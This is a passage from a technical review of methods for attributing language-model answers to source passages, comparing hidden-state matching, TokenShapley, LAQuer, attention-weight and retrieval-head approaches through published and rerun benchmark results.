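For every model, accuracy was higher for spans that came later in the answer. Phukan and colleagues think this is because later tokens have more text before them. They didn't test this explanation, and late spans may differ from early ones in other ways, such as length.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, found evidence that missing context does matter. For example, an answer might state that a company earned one million and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013 respectively. The model processes "one" before it reaches either year, so the hidden state of "one" can't show which year's earnings it refers to. To fix this, they use a parser to find the verb that a word belongs to and the other words attached to that verb, then add the matches for those words to the matches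 for the word itself.

This raised accuracy when they matched each token separately and added up the scores. With hidden states from Qwen2 7B, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 89.4% on QuoteSum and from 73.1% to 81.9% on Verifiability-Granular. With Llama 2 7B, it rose from 80.1% to 88.6% and from 65.3% to 80.3%. When they instead averaged the hidden states of all the added words, as Phukan and colleagues do for a span, accuracy fell in all four comparisons. Averaging a whole clause probably blurs the detail that distinguishes one source from another.

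Even without the added words, matching tokens separately beat averaging by 0.8 to 6 points in three of the four comparisons and was 0.4 points behind in the fourth.

### Later reruns scored lower

Two groups have rerun the original method, and neither matched the published accuracy. Ding, Luo and colleagues used a fixed window of 8 tokens, and *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used windows of 10 or 15. Both groups took hidden states from the middle layer.

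| Model | Rerun by | QuoteSum: published | QuoteSum: rerun | Verifiability-Granular: published | Verifiability-Granular: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Ding, Luo and colleagues | 87.5% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 64.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Xiao and colleagues | 90.0% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 71.3% |
| Yi 6B | Xiao and colleagues | 89.2% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 61.5% |

Each group also ran a newer model. Ding, Luo and colleagues got 80.4% and 67.1% with Qwen2, and Xiao and colleagues got 83.9% and 70.8% with a Llama 3 model. Three of the five reruns on Verifiability-Granular fell below the 68.2% that BM25 reached by counting keywords. The clear lead over keyword search in the 2024 results therefore depends on details of the setup.

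Neither the number of anchors nor the window length (10 or 15 tokens) explains the gap. Xiao and colleagues tried 15 and 25 anchors with both window lengths, and no single change moved accuracy by more than about 2 points, or around four examples in a test set of this size. Their results are mixed, although they conclude that larger windows and more anchors help. Longer windows slightly raised accuracy for Llama 3 and slightly lowered it for Yi. Extra anchors made no difference in two of the six comparisons and lowered accuracy in one.

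A more likely cause is the choice of layer, since Phukan and colleagues selected the best one for each model. Some model versions also differed. Fixed windows may also be a cause, because the original method tries every length up to the maximum and can fit the window to the span. A ten-token window centred on "Varga" at the end of S1 would extend into S2 and include the second "Varga". Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

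The choice of baseline figures affects how far ahead later methods appear. *RCStat* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares its attention-based scores with the published figures and is less than 2 points ahead on Verifiability-Granular. The same scores would be 8 to 18 points ahead of the reruns.

Xiao and colleagues also tested hidden-state matching on a long list of randomly generated keys and values, from which the model had to return the value for a given key. Hidden-state matching found the source in 91% of cases with Llama 3 and 73% with Mistral, while an exact text search finds it every time. For anyone who only needs to locate copied text, an exact search is therefore the better first step, and hidden states can then be used to choose between several matches.

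### Does a match show what the model used?

Neither dataset can test the original idea that a model keeps track of its own copying, because the tested models only read the answers and didn't write them. Schuster and colleagues had people write the QuoteSum answers, and Liu and colleagues collected the Verifiability answers from commercial search engines. The models' accuracy therefore shows how well their hidden states link a phrase to its source, regardless of who copied it. This makes the method useful for finding text that supports an answer, but the results don't show whether it can find the text that influenced a model's answer.

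Ding, Luo and colleagues tested whether the passages chosen by hidden-state matching influence the answer. They had Llama 2 and Qwen2 write answers, used the method to pick a passage for each span, and deleted that passage. For Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, this lowered the span's log-probability by 5.85. Deleting a random passage lowered it by 0.81, and deleting the most influential passage, found by trying every one, lowered it by 6.41. Across two datasets and both models, deleting the chosen passage produced 86% to 95% of the largest possible drop.

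For copied text, the best match is usually also a passage that the answer depended on. The test made this easier by including only spans that an earlier check had identified as sensitive to the context. A span that the model could have produced from memory would be harder, because it would match the document just as well.

The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt that the method relies on a record of copying. Matching Qwen2's answers with Llama 2's hidden states produced a drop of 5.97, slightly more than with Qwen2's own. Llama 2 had no part in writing those answers, so the match must come from similarities between the answer and the document that any capable model can detect. A user can therefore trace a closed model's answers with the hidden states of an open one.

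### TokenShapley: crediting the tokens that predict the answer

Xiao and colleagues' TokenShapley also compares hidden states, but uses ones that represent the text before each token. It stores every context token together with a vector for the words leading up to it. To attribute an answer token, it computes a vector for the question and the answer so far, then looks up the most similar stored vectors. In effect, it finds where in the context the answer token follows similar text.

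The nearest stored entries then vote on what the next token should be. TokenShapley gives each context token credit according to how much it helps this vote produce the token that actually appears in the answer. The credit is a *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. Suppose that the $N$ context tokens join the vote one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be 1 when the entries in a set $S$ predict the right token and 0 otherwise, and let $B_\pi$ be the set of tokens that join before token $z$ in the order $\pi$. The value of $z$ is

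$$\phi_z=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi\cup\{z\}\big)-v\big(B_\pi\big)\Big].$$

This is the average change that $z$ makes over all $N!$ possible orders. Checking every order would normally be impossible for a long context, but nearest-neighbour voting allows an exact shortcut whose computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Xiao and colleagues let only the nearest entry vote, which reduces the computation further.

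Suppose that the answer token is "Varga" and the three nearest entries, from closest to furthest, are "Varga" in S1, "Lorn" in S2 and "Varga" in S2. The nearest entry that has joined so far decides the prediction. There are six possible orders:

- "Varga" in S1 turns a failed prediction into a correct one in five of them, so its value is 5/6. The exception is when "Varga" in S2 joins first and S1's comes straight after it.
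- "Varga" in S2 helps only when it joins first, which happens in two orders, so its value is 1/3.
- "Lorn" spoils a correct prediction in one order, so its value is −1/6.

Adding up the token values in each sentence gives S1 a score of 5/6 and S2 a score of 1/6. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), which reuses TokenShapley with hidden states from the model's final layer, replaces negative values with zero before adding. In this example, that would raise S2's score to 1/3.

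TokenShapley reached 91% to 93% on QuoteSum and 82% to 85% on Verifiability-Granular. Xiao and colleagues report a gain of 11 to 23 percentage points over their own rerun of hidden-state matching on Verifiability-Granular. Over the published hidden-state matching figures for the same models, the gain is about 7 points on Verifiability-Granular and about 2 on QuoteSum. TokenShapley also found every source in the key-value test.

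TokenShapley's advantage over hidden-state matching was larger on Natural Questions, where the context is a Wikipedia page and the task is to find the sentences that contain the answer. With five sentences returned, TokenShapley had an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.41 for ContextCite and 0.18 for hidden-state matching. In one example about the American football player with the most wins, TokenShapley gave the correct sentence a score of 16.8. It also gave a score of 2.8 to a sentence about another player's "record for wins", which the annotators had not marked. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the similar wording.

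TokenShapley's Shapley value measures how context tokens affect the vote among stored entries, not how they influence the language model, since computing it doesn't involve removing anything from the model's input. Xiao and colleagues tested that influence separately on summaries of news articles, by deleting the top-scoring sentences. Deleting the sentences TokenShapley chose lowered the log-probability of Llama 3's summaries by 1.01, compared with 0.72 for hidden-state matching. For Mistral, the drops were 1.33 and 0.30. ContextCite, which learns from deletions of this kind, produced drops of 1.38 for Llama 3 and 1.48 for Mistral. Hidden-state matching did much worse here than in the test by Ding, Luo and colleagues, although the two experiments also differed in how much text they deleted and how they chose the spans.

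TokenShapley is also limited to copied wording, because it can give positive credit only to context tokens that are identical to the answer token. If the model answers that Varga "drew up the plans", the word "designed" in S1 receives no credit, and S1 gets credit only for the words that the two sentences share. Hidden-state matching doesn't require identical tokens, and its accuracy fell by only a few points when Phukan and colleagues tested it on reworded QuoteSum answers.

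## What happens to matching when the answer is paraphrased or reordered?

Hidden-state matching loses only a few points of accuracy when an answer rewords its source but keeps the names. It usually fails to find supporting text for summaries and long answers that a model wrote freely. The experiments behind these two results differ in much more than wording, so they don't show how much paraphrase alone hurts matching. There is almost no direct evidence on reordering.

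### Rewording that keeps the names

To test paraphrase, Phukan and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the copied spans in QuoteSum's answers, telling it to leave entities, such as names of people and places, unchanged. A span like "designed by Ines Varga" might become "drawn up by Ines Varga". Each method then had to find the passage that the original span came from.

| Method | Copied spans | Reworded spans |
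|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching, Llama-7b | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Hidden-state matching, Mistral-7b | 90.0% | 87.1% |
| Hidden-state matching, Yi-6b | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Hidden-state matching, OPT-350m | 75.3% | 71.2% |
| MonoT5, a trained ranking model | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| GTR, which compares text embeddings | 72.6% | 71.8% |
| BM25, which scores shared keywords | 75.7% | 74.0% |

Phukan and colleagues report that every method lost 1 to 3 points, although OPT-350m lost 4. They concluded that the test was too easy to show much, and the BM25 result supports them. BM25 only counts shared words, so a paraphrase that removed the identifying words would have hurt it badly. It lost less than 2 points, probably because the paraphrases kept the names. With only three or four passages to choose from, a name is often enough to identify the right one. Hidden-state matching may also have succeeded by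 matching names such as "Ines Varga", so the scores don't show whether it can match reworded phrases such as "drawn up" and "designed".

The test also left out the first half of the method, which uses a similarity threshold to identify the answer tokens that come from the document, and took the spans from QuoteSum's annotations instead. A reworded token should be less similar to its source than a copied one, so in practice the method might treat it as glue text and give it no source.

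Phukan and colleagues also show one case in which the method traced part of a Spanish answer to an English document. That would be hard to do by matching words alone, but one case doesn't show how often the method works.

### LAQuer: free-form answers and exact spans

Hirsch and colleagues set a harder task called Localized Attribution Queries, or LAQuer. A reader highlights part of an answer, and the system returns the exact spans of source text that support it. For example, the reader might want to check only the date in a sentence that also names a designer and a town.

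Their procedure starts with *decontextualisation*, rewriting a statement so it can be understood alone. Suppose an answer reads "Ines Varga designed the bridge. She was born in Lorn", and the reader highlights the second sentence. GPT-4o rewrites it as "Ines Varga was born in Lorn". The procedure then maps the rewritten statement back to the answer and adds the name from the first sentence to the highlight. This helps because matching compares the hidden states of words in the answer, and the hidden state of "She" may carry little information about who she is.

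The next step is to find the evidence. For highlighted spans $o_1,\dots,o_n$ in an answer $o$, let $I(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid o)$ be what they mean in the context of the whole answer. The source spans $s_1,\dots,s_m$, joined together, have to entail that meaning:

$$\text{concat}(s_1,\dots,s_m)\models I(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid o).$$

A source that says only "She was born in Lorn" doesn't meet this condition. The system also has to return the text that identifies her as Varga.

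Hirsch and colleagues compared prompting GPT-4o to copy out the spans with their own reimplementation of hidden-state matching, which used Llama 3.1 8B. To simulate readers' highlights, they had GPT-4o split each answer into small facts and then located the words of each fact in the answer. They sampled ten facts per answer from a test set of 65 summarisation tasks, each with several news articles, and 45 questions that called for long answers.

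They also varied whether the methods searched all the source documents or only the passages that Attribute First had preselected. The table gives the AutoAIS scores.

| Text to attribute | Text to search | Returning all of it | Prompted GPT-4o | Hidden-state matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | all documents | 82.2% | 62.5% | 18.0% |
| Summaries | preselected spans | 80.3% | 71.5% | 28.6% |
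| Long answers | all documents | 69.5% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Long answers | preselected spans | 88.0% | 83.0% | 46.6% |

Matching did better when it had less text to search, but it was still more than 35 points behind prompting. The comparison is imperfect because Attribute First also wrote different answers, which may have stayed closer to the selected passages.

These scores measure whether the returned text supports the facts as worded in the answer. Hirsch and colleagues also checked whether it supported the decontextualised facts. For summaries, with all the documents to search, the score for prompting fell to 49.7% and the score for matching fell to 13.1%. For long answers, the scores hardly changed.

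Preselection made the problem of missing names worse. The preselected spans, returned whole, supported 80.3% of the facts in the summaries as worded, but only 58.0% after decontextualisation. The spans often contained a claim but not the name of the person or event it was about. A method applied after preselection can't recover a name that preselection left out.

When there were all the documents to search, prompting scored lower in the researchers' small human check than under AutoAIS, with 39.0% against 49.7% for decontextualised facts from summaries and 59.5% against 65.4% for those from long answers. But the researchers checked only prompting and the unlocalised text by hand, so the low scores for matching rest entirely on an entailment model. The model might reject a window that breaks off mid-sentence when a person would accept it, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than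 40 points.

### How much of the gap is due to paraphrase?

More thorough paraphrasing may not explain why accuracy is near 87% on reworded QuoteSum but the score on LAQuer's summaries is 18%, because the two experiments also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Reworded QuoteSum | LAQuer, all documents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Written by people from copied spans, which GPT-4 then reworded | Written freely by a model |
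| What the method has to find | One of about 3.4 passages | Exact spans in documents with about 1,700 to 4,600 content words |
| What counts as success | The right passage ranks first | The returned text entails the fact |
| Layer for matching | The best one for each model | Layer 5 of a model that Phukan and colleagues hadn't tested |

Prompting results give a rough idea of how much harder LAQuer is than QuoteSum for any method. GPT-4 found the right passage for 90.6% of the copied spans in QuoteSum, while GPT-4o scored 62.5% and 65.1% on LAQuer. Prompting therefore dropped by 25 to 28 points, compared with about 70 for matching. The two scales measure different things, so this comparison is only suggestive. Paraphrase is one of several possible reasons why matching seems to have suffered more.

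The choice of layer may also have affected the results. In LAQuer, Hirsch and colleagues used layer 5 and a threshold of 0.7 because these gave the highest F1 in the original results. But that F1 measured the detection of copied tokens, which suits early layers, and early layers did badly at choosing between several occurrences of a phrase. LAQuer may have tested matching on free-form text with a layer better suited to copied text. Reruns on the original datasets had already lost up to 16 points, even though the wording had not changed.

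Requiring exact spans also affects the results. In the long answers, the preselected text averaged only 43 content words, and returning all of it would have supported 88.0% of the facts. Matching cut it to 14 words and supported 46.6% of the facts, while prompting cut it to 17 words and supported 83.0%. Document size can't explain this loss, because there was so little text to search. Matching either picked the wrong words or left out words needed to support the fact. QuoteSum's score would not have detected either error, because it counts any window in the right passage as correct.

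Small sources can lower attribution quality even without matching. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) compared citations of different sizes while keeping the total amount of cited text constant. Across four models, attribution quality was 2% to 97% higher (median 40%) with the best-performing size than with fine-grained citation. In one failure, dividing the context into sentences separated the name "Alberic III" from the relationship the answer described. The models wrote these citations themselves, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hidden-state matching.

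Ding, Luo and colleagues credited whole documents rather than exact spans. They used questions from ASQA and ELI5, two datasets that call for long answers, and supplied five retrieved documents with each question. A model wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then deleted the citations and used hidden-state matching to choose new ones for the same text.

| Model and dataset | F1 of the model's own citations | F1 of hidden-state matching |
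|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, ASQA | 55.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2, ELI5 | 30.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama 2, ASQA | 53.6 | 27.1 |
| Llama 2, ELI5 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

The same version of matching had found the right passage for 80.4% of QuoteSum's copied spans with Qwen2, so its weak results on ASQA suggest that exact boundaries don't explain everything. But these results don't isolate the effect of paraphrase, because the method also had to attribute whole sentences instead of short spans, and a fixed similarity threshold decided how many documents it cited. A poor threshold would have lowered F1 even if the best match was usually right. The researchers also didn't report how much of each answer was copied.

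A cleaner experiment would keep the documents, facts, layer and scoring fixed and change only the wording. It could start with "designed by Ines Varga", move to "drawn up by Ines Varga", and then replace the name with a description such as "the architect from Lorn". The reworded QuoteSum test comes closest to this design, but it keeps the names. So far, we can conclude only that light rewording does little harm when the task is to find a passage. Heavier rewording could account for anywhere from a little to most of the LAQuer gap.

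### Newer tests on reworded text

More recently, *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related approach on reworded text. The approach also matches windows of text, but it uses separate embedding models instead of the hidden states of a language model that has read the context and answer together. The main test set has 71 sentences from answers that a Qwen model wrote to ten Chinese questions, using real web pages. Scores based on shared wording were close to zero for nearly every sentence.

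For 84.5% of the sentences, the best window in a page was more similar to the sentence than the whole page was. This is a weak test, because the method chooses the window for its similarity, while menus and other clutter dilute the page's vector. A higher similarity also doesn't show that the window contains the evidence.

Hou and colleagues then replaced random tokens in sentences. With 75% of the tokens replaced, embedding similarity was still 0.95, while word-based measures had dropped to 0.26. They see this as graceful degradation, but a similarity of 0.95 for a sentence that is three-quarters random suggests that the measure is barely sensitive to meaning. The test is also a poor guide to how the method handles paraphrase, because a paraphrase changes only the words, while random replacement also destroys the meaning, and the real answers averaged only 0.21 with their best windows.

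A third result helps to explain failures in long documents. Hou and colleagues had the method identify whether each sentence came from the user's prompt, a web page or the model's own knowledge. It was right 72.5% of the time on average when it chose one window per document before comparing documents, and 49.7% when it compared the answer with every input sentence. A web page had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user's prompt had two or three. Among thousands of web sentences, a few will look similar to the answer by chance, so the method tends to choose the web page. The same problem could have affected matching in LAQuer, where any of many wrong windows could score well by chance.

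*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reworded the sources instead of the answer. Its method traces a chatbot's unsafe reply to the earlier conversation turns that led to it. The test paraphrased each of the user's turns and left the chatbot's turns unchanged. The rate of false attributions in conversations with no relevant turn barely moved, from 26.6% to 27.0%. But the scores before and after paraphrasing had an average rank correlation of only 0.419, where 1 would mean that the turns stayed in the same order. A stable error rate can therefore hide large changes in which source ranks first. The task differs from question answering, but the same check would work for hidden-state matching. The reworded QuoteSum results give only average accuracy, so some attributions may have changed from wrong to right while others changed from right to wrong.

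### Does matching notice word order?

Some reordering doesn't change the meaning. "After four years of construction, the bridge opened in 1931" means the same as S4, so a method that ignores word order would match the two well. In other cases, the order determines who did what. "Varga taught Orsi" and "Orsi taught Varga" use the same words for opposite claims, and a method that ignores order can't tell them apart.

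There is no direct evidence of how hidden-state matching behaves on paraphrased or reordered answers. No published test of it appears to reorder answers while keeping their words. Predictions therefore have to rest on how the method works and on tests of other models.

The main concern is that averaging can lose word order. If each word had one fixed vector, "dog chased human" and "human chased dog" would have the same average, an example from *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024). Unlike fixed vectors, hidden states after the first layers also reflect the surrounding words. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) shows that they can encode a word's role. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell subjects from objects using the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. In the higher layers, the classifiers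 were accurate even when the two nouns had swapped places.

Averaging can still lose information that the separate hidden states contain. Suppose the first three numbers of each vector identify the word, and the fourth is 1 for a subject, −1 for an object and 0 for a verb.

| Sentence | Varga | taught | Orsi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Varga taught Orsi" | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
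| "Orsi taught Varga" | (3, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |

The roles cancel out, so the averages have a cosine similarity of 1 even though each noun's vector differs between the two sources. Matching each token separately would keep the distinction. The vectors for "Varga" as subject and as object have a cosine similarity of 0.8, as do those for "Orsi". For the answer "Varga taught Orsi", the correct source would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the reversed one 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.6.

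Real hidden states won't cancel exactly. A model that processes text from left to right computes each word's state from that word and the ones before it, so the average keeps some trace of their order. BERT uses the words on both sides, so the results for its hidden states may not hold for models that use only earlier text.

A test for sentence embeddings could be adapted to show how much word order survives averaging. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a version with the meaning changed. One type of change swaps roles, so that a snake biting a tiger becomes a tiger biting a snake. The altered sentence usually shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. Two people checked 200 altered sentences, covering all types of change, and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly every case.

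A method that mostly counts shared words would tend to rank the role-swapped sentence above the true paraphrase. Testing hidden-state matching on these sets would show whether it makes the same mistake. Results for embedding models wouldn't answer that question, because developers train many of them to compare sentences, whereas the hidden states in Phukan and colleagues' method come from models trained to predict the next token.

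Earlier models could ignore word order even when the task seemed to require it. *Out of Order* (2020) tested models trained to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, after shuffling the words of one sentence in each pair. On one dataset, more than 83% of the models' previously correct answers stayed the same. The models could represent word order, but their training examples had apparently not required them to use it.

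Harmless reordering might also cause errors, because a word's hidden state depends on the text before it. In S4, "construction" comes after "The bridge opened in 1931", but in the reordered answer it comes before any of those words. The question may already have mentioned the bridge, but the two hidden states still reflect different text. Phukan and colleagues found lower accuracy for spans near the start of an answer, so moving a phrase to the front could make it harder to trace. A direct test would be to reorder the clauses of the same answer and see whether the attribution changes.

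### Evidence in several places

Hidden-state matching returns one continuous window for each span of the answer. "The bridge, designed by Ines Varga, opened in 1931" needs S1 for the designer and S4 for the date. One window could cover both, but it would include the two irrelevant sentences about Lorn between them. If the two facts were in different documents, no window could cover both.

Splitting the sentence into smaller spans gives each one its own window. LAQuer does this when a highlight consists of separate pieces, but splitting doesn't help when the evidence for a single phrase is scattered. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a summary says the US Supreme Court's coming term will address "several contentious issues". The prompted model gathered passages about union dues, affirmative action, voting, abortion clinics and the death penalty. Hidden-state matching found text about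 the start of the term and the litigation over abortion clinics, but also added an unrelated sentence about a political scandal.

Matching did much better in another example, where the evidence was in one sentence and the method searched only preselected text. The summary said that Democrats complained about Republicans "keeping important records", and the method returned a sentence saying that Republicans had "withheld documents". The summary paraphrases the key phrase, but both texts contain "Democrats", "Republicans" and a form of "complain".

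Freely written summaries tend to draw on more of a document's sentences than copied ones do. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from the document, starting with the least relevant, and after each removal recalculated SummaC, an automatic score for whether a document supports a summary. For summaries made of copied sentences, the number of document sentences that mattered most matched the number of sentences in the summary. For freely written summaries, more of the document affected the score, and individual sentences gave weaker support.

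They also had annotators compare attributions to one source sentence, shown with its neighbours, with attributions to three. Three sentences gave better support, but the extra ones were sometimes only loosely related or contradicted the summary. Returning more windows would likewise reduce the risk of missing evidence but give the reader more to check.

### Are summaries easier to attribute if they start from an extract?

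B and colleagues changed how the model writes instead of improving the attribution method. For *abstractive* summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents directly. For *hybrid* summaries, the program occams first picked important sentences, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote them as a readable paragraph without adding facts. A sentence-embedding model chose three source sentences for each summary sentence, and people judged whether those source sentences supported it.

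The annotators found full support more often for the hybrid summaries on all three datasets. For hybrids, the rate was at least 74% on news articles and cybersecurity reports, and 58.9% on messages and news about disasters. The chosen sentences also contradicted the hybrid summaries less often, or equally often:

| Dataset and annotators | Contradictions, hybrid | Contradictions, abstractive |
|---|---|---|
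| News articles | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Cybersecurity, general analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cybersecurity, experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Disaster reports | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Each figure appears to come from 90 judgements, by three people who each read 30 examples. The largest gap, on news articles, is therefore between about 12 contradictions and 5. The annotators also disagreed widely. In the cybersecurity data, one general analyst marked 16 contradictions across both kinds of summary, another marked 3 and the third marked none.

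A bigger problem for the comparison is that the method chose its three sentences from the extract alone for hybrid summaries, but had to search the original documents for abstractive ones. The news extracts usually had about five sentences, so picking three at random would include any particular one 60% of the time. The higher support for hybrids might therefore come mostly from the shorter search rather than the wording. The same doubt applies to LAQuer's results for preselected spans.

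The shorter search helps a reader who wants to check a summary. Each sentence in the extract is copied, so an exact text search can locate it in the full document. However, the summary can include only what the extract contains, and the rewriting step can still change the facts. In one hybrid summary, a widow had known an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but in the source she had been married to him for that long.

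Some contradictions came from matching a sentence about the right event at the wrong time. News articles and disaster reports describe events as they develop, so an early report and a later one can use nearly the same words for different facts, and an embedding can capture the shared topic but not the change in facts. B and colleagues found these errors in both of these datasets but not in the cybersecurity reports, where each summary covered a single document.

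## Do attention weights find evidence that similarity misses?

Attention weights can point to evidence that shares no wording with the answer. In one experiment on freely written answers, they led to much better citations than hidden-state matching. On copied and translated text, though, the plain versions of the two methods perform about equally well. Attention-based methods depend heavily on which heads they use, and a high weight on a passage doesn't show that the answer came from it.

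### What an attention weight measures

Hidden-state matching compares two hidden states as they are. An attention head first converts them into other vectors, using matrices that the model learned in training. The token that the head is processing gets a *query* $q$, and each token it can read from gets a *key* $k_j$. The attention weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

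where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1.

Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a head can connect two tokens that have little in common. Suppose a model has written "The plans for the Alder Bridge were drawn up by" and is about to write "Ines". The query could represent the need for a designer's name, and the key for "Ines" in S1 could mark it as a name that follows "designed by", so the two could match even though "drawn up" and "designed" are different words.

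The relevant weights here are those computed at "by", because the model predicts each token from the position before it. Attention methods for these models therefore have to use the weights from one position before the traced word.

Two things make these weights harder to interpret. Heads often put a lot of weight on the first token or on punctuation, a pattern called an *attention sink*. A token's hidden state also contains information from the text before it, so a head that attends to the full stop after S1 may be using information from the whole sentence.

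### Why averaging over heads is unreliable

A model has hundreds of heads or more, and most of them do something other than fetch the answer. Suppose one head in ten fetches it, giving S1 a weight of 0.6 and S4 a weight of 0.1, while each of the other nine gives S1 0.05 and S4 0.2. The average is 0.105 for S1 and 0.19 for S4, so the method credits the sentence about the opening date, even though the one useful head gave six times as much weight to the sentence about the designer.

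In the earlier example from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, one attention head picked out the field-goal distances in a football article that were needed for the answer, but the average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token. Averaging works well for some models and very badly for others, so a user can't assume it will work for a new one.

### Retrieval heads

The alternative is to find the heads that fetch information from the context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called these *retrieval heads*. They planted a short answer, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model to find it. A head gets credit for a needle token if the head's highest weight is on that token at the moment when the model generates the same token. If $a$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that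 head $h$ copied, its score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap a|}{|a|}.$$

Fewer than 5% of attention heads qualify as retrieval heads, but the score used to identify them counts only copying. A head that attends to "designed" while the model writes "drew up" gets no credit. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may therefore miss heads that help with paraphrase or reasoning. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a broader score for question answering, the share of a head's attention that goes to the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and nearby tokens.

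Copying and paraphrasing seem to use different attention heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy individual tokens, while others copy whole words as units of meaning and also help translate words. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it. A head chosen for its performance on copied answers may therefore be the wrong one to read when the answer is a paraphrase.

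Even the broader score only measures where a head reads from, which can differ from what it contributes to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give an example in which a head reads "Eiffel Tower" and pushes the model towards the name "Yuki". They measure this push directly. For each token $j$, the head has a value vector $v_j$, which holds the information it passes on, and a matrix $W_O$ that converts this into an update to the model's hidden state. If $u_y$ is the direction that makes the answer token $y$ more likely, the contribution from token $j$ is

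$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\,u_y^{\top}W_O v_j.$$

In their illustration, head A has a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but a contribution near zero, because the information it passes on is unrelated to "Yuki". Head B has a weight of 0.08 but a contribution of 1.3, so choosing the head by attention weight would pick head A, which contributes less.

Gema and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much more they contributed from the needle than from an equal length of other text. They disabled the top 50 in Qwen3-8B and tested it on NoLiMa, where a model has to understand the needle instead of matching its words. The score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0.000, compared with 0.292 when they disabled 50 heads chosen by the copying score. On MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, disabling their own top 50 cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08, while recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic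 held up.

They also ran a version that ranked heads by attention alone. Disabling its top 50 heads left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148, so attention identified important heads much better than copying did. But it was less reliable across models. In Qwen3-32B, the score was 0.346 with attention alone and 0.077 with the full method, although attention alone did better in Gemma-3-27B. These experiments identify important heads when the answer and the needle's position are already known, but they don't test whether the same scores would give a reader good attributions.

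### AttnAttrib: choosing a single head

Basu and colleagues developed AttnAttrib, which traces an answer using only one attention head. To find that head, they needed questions where they could tell whether the answer came from the context or from memory. They had Llama-3-70B write a context for each of 1,000 factual questions. In one version, they replaced the answer with a plausible alternative, so a passage about the Antarctic mountain Vinson Massif placed it in Africa. In the other, they replaced the answer with a dash, so a model that answers "Antarctica" has to rely on memory.

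They then used *patching* to find the heads that carry the answer from the context:

1. Run the model on the altered context and record the probability of its answer, such as "Africa".
2. Run it again on a corrupted input about a different subject and place.
3. Copy one head's output from the second run into the first, at the position where the model predicts the answer, and keep the other components as they were.
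4. Measure how far the probability of "Africa" falls.

A large fall means the head was carrying information the answer needed. About ten heads accounted for nearly all the probability when models answered from the context, compared with more than 30 when they answered from memory. Disabling the components that carried context answers in Llama-3-8B cut its accuracy on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered contexts, from 0.84 to 0.12.

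The last step was to pick a head whose weights are concentrated in one place. Basu and colleagues measured this by *entropy*. If $p_j$ is the share of the head's attention to the context that goes to token $j$,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j.$$

For four tokens, shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.29, while equal shares give 1.39. Low entropy alone isn't enough, because a head could concentrate on the same useless token every time. But among the heads that passed the patching test, those with the lowest entropy mostly focused on the answer's position in the context.

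To attribute an answer, AttnAttrib records this head's weights as the model generates each token. For each answer token, it finds the sentence containing the context token with the highest weight. It then ranks these sentences and returns the top few. This requires no extra run of the model.

AttnAttrib beat four alternatives on short copied answers: two ways of prompting the model for evidence, a search for the most similar sentence, and a method based on gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would affect the answer. On single-hop HotpotQA questions, its F1 was about 20% higher. It also picked the right occurrence in examples where the answer appeared in several places. But Basu and colleagues didn't compare it with hidden-state matching, so these results don't show which is better.

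They also removed the top-ranked sentences and measured the change in the log-probability of longer answers. The change was consistently large compared with the alternatives, which suggests that the sentences influenced the answers. But here too, the models had been prompted to answer with exact sentences from the context.

### More hops and yes/no answers

The head came from questions that involve no chain of facts. On HotpotQA questions with more hops, F1 was lower:

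| Hops | Vicuna 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

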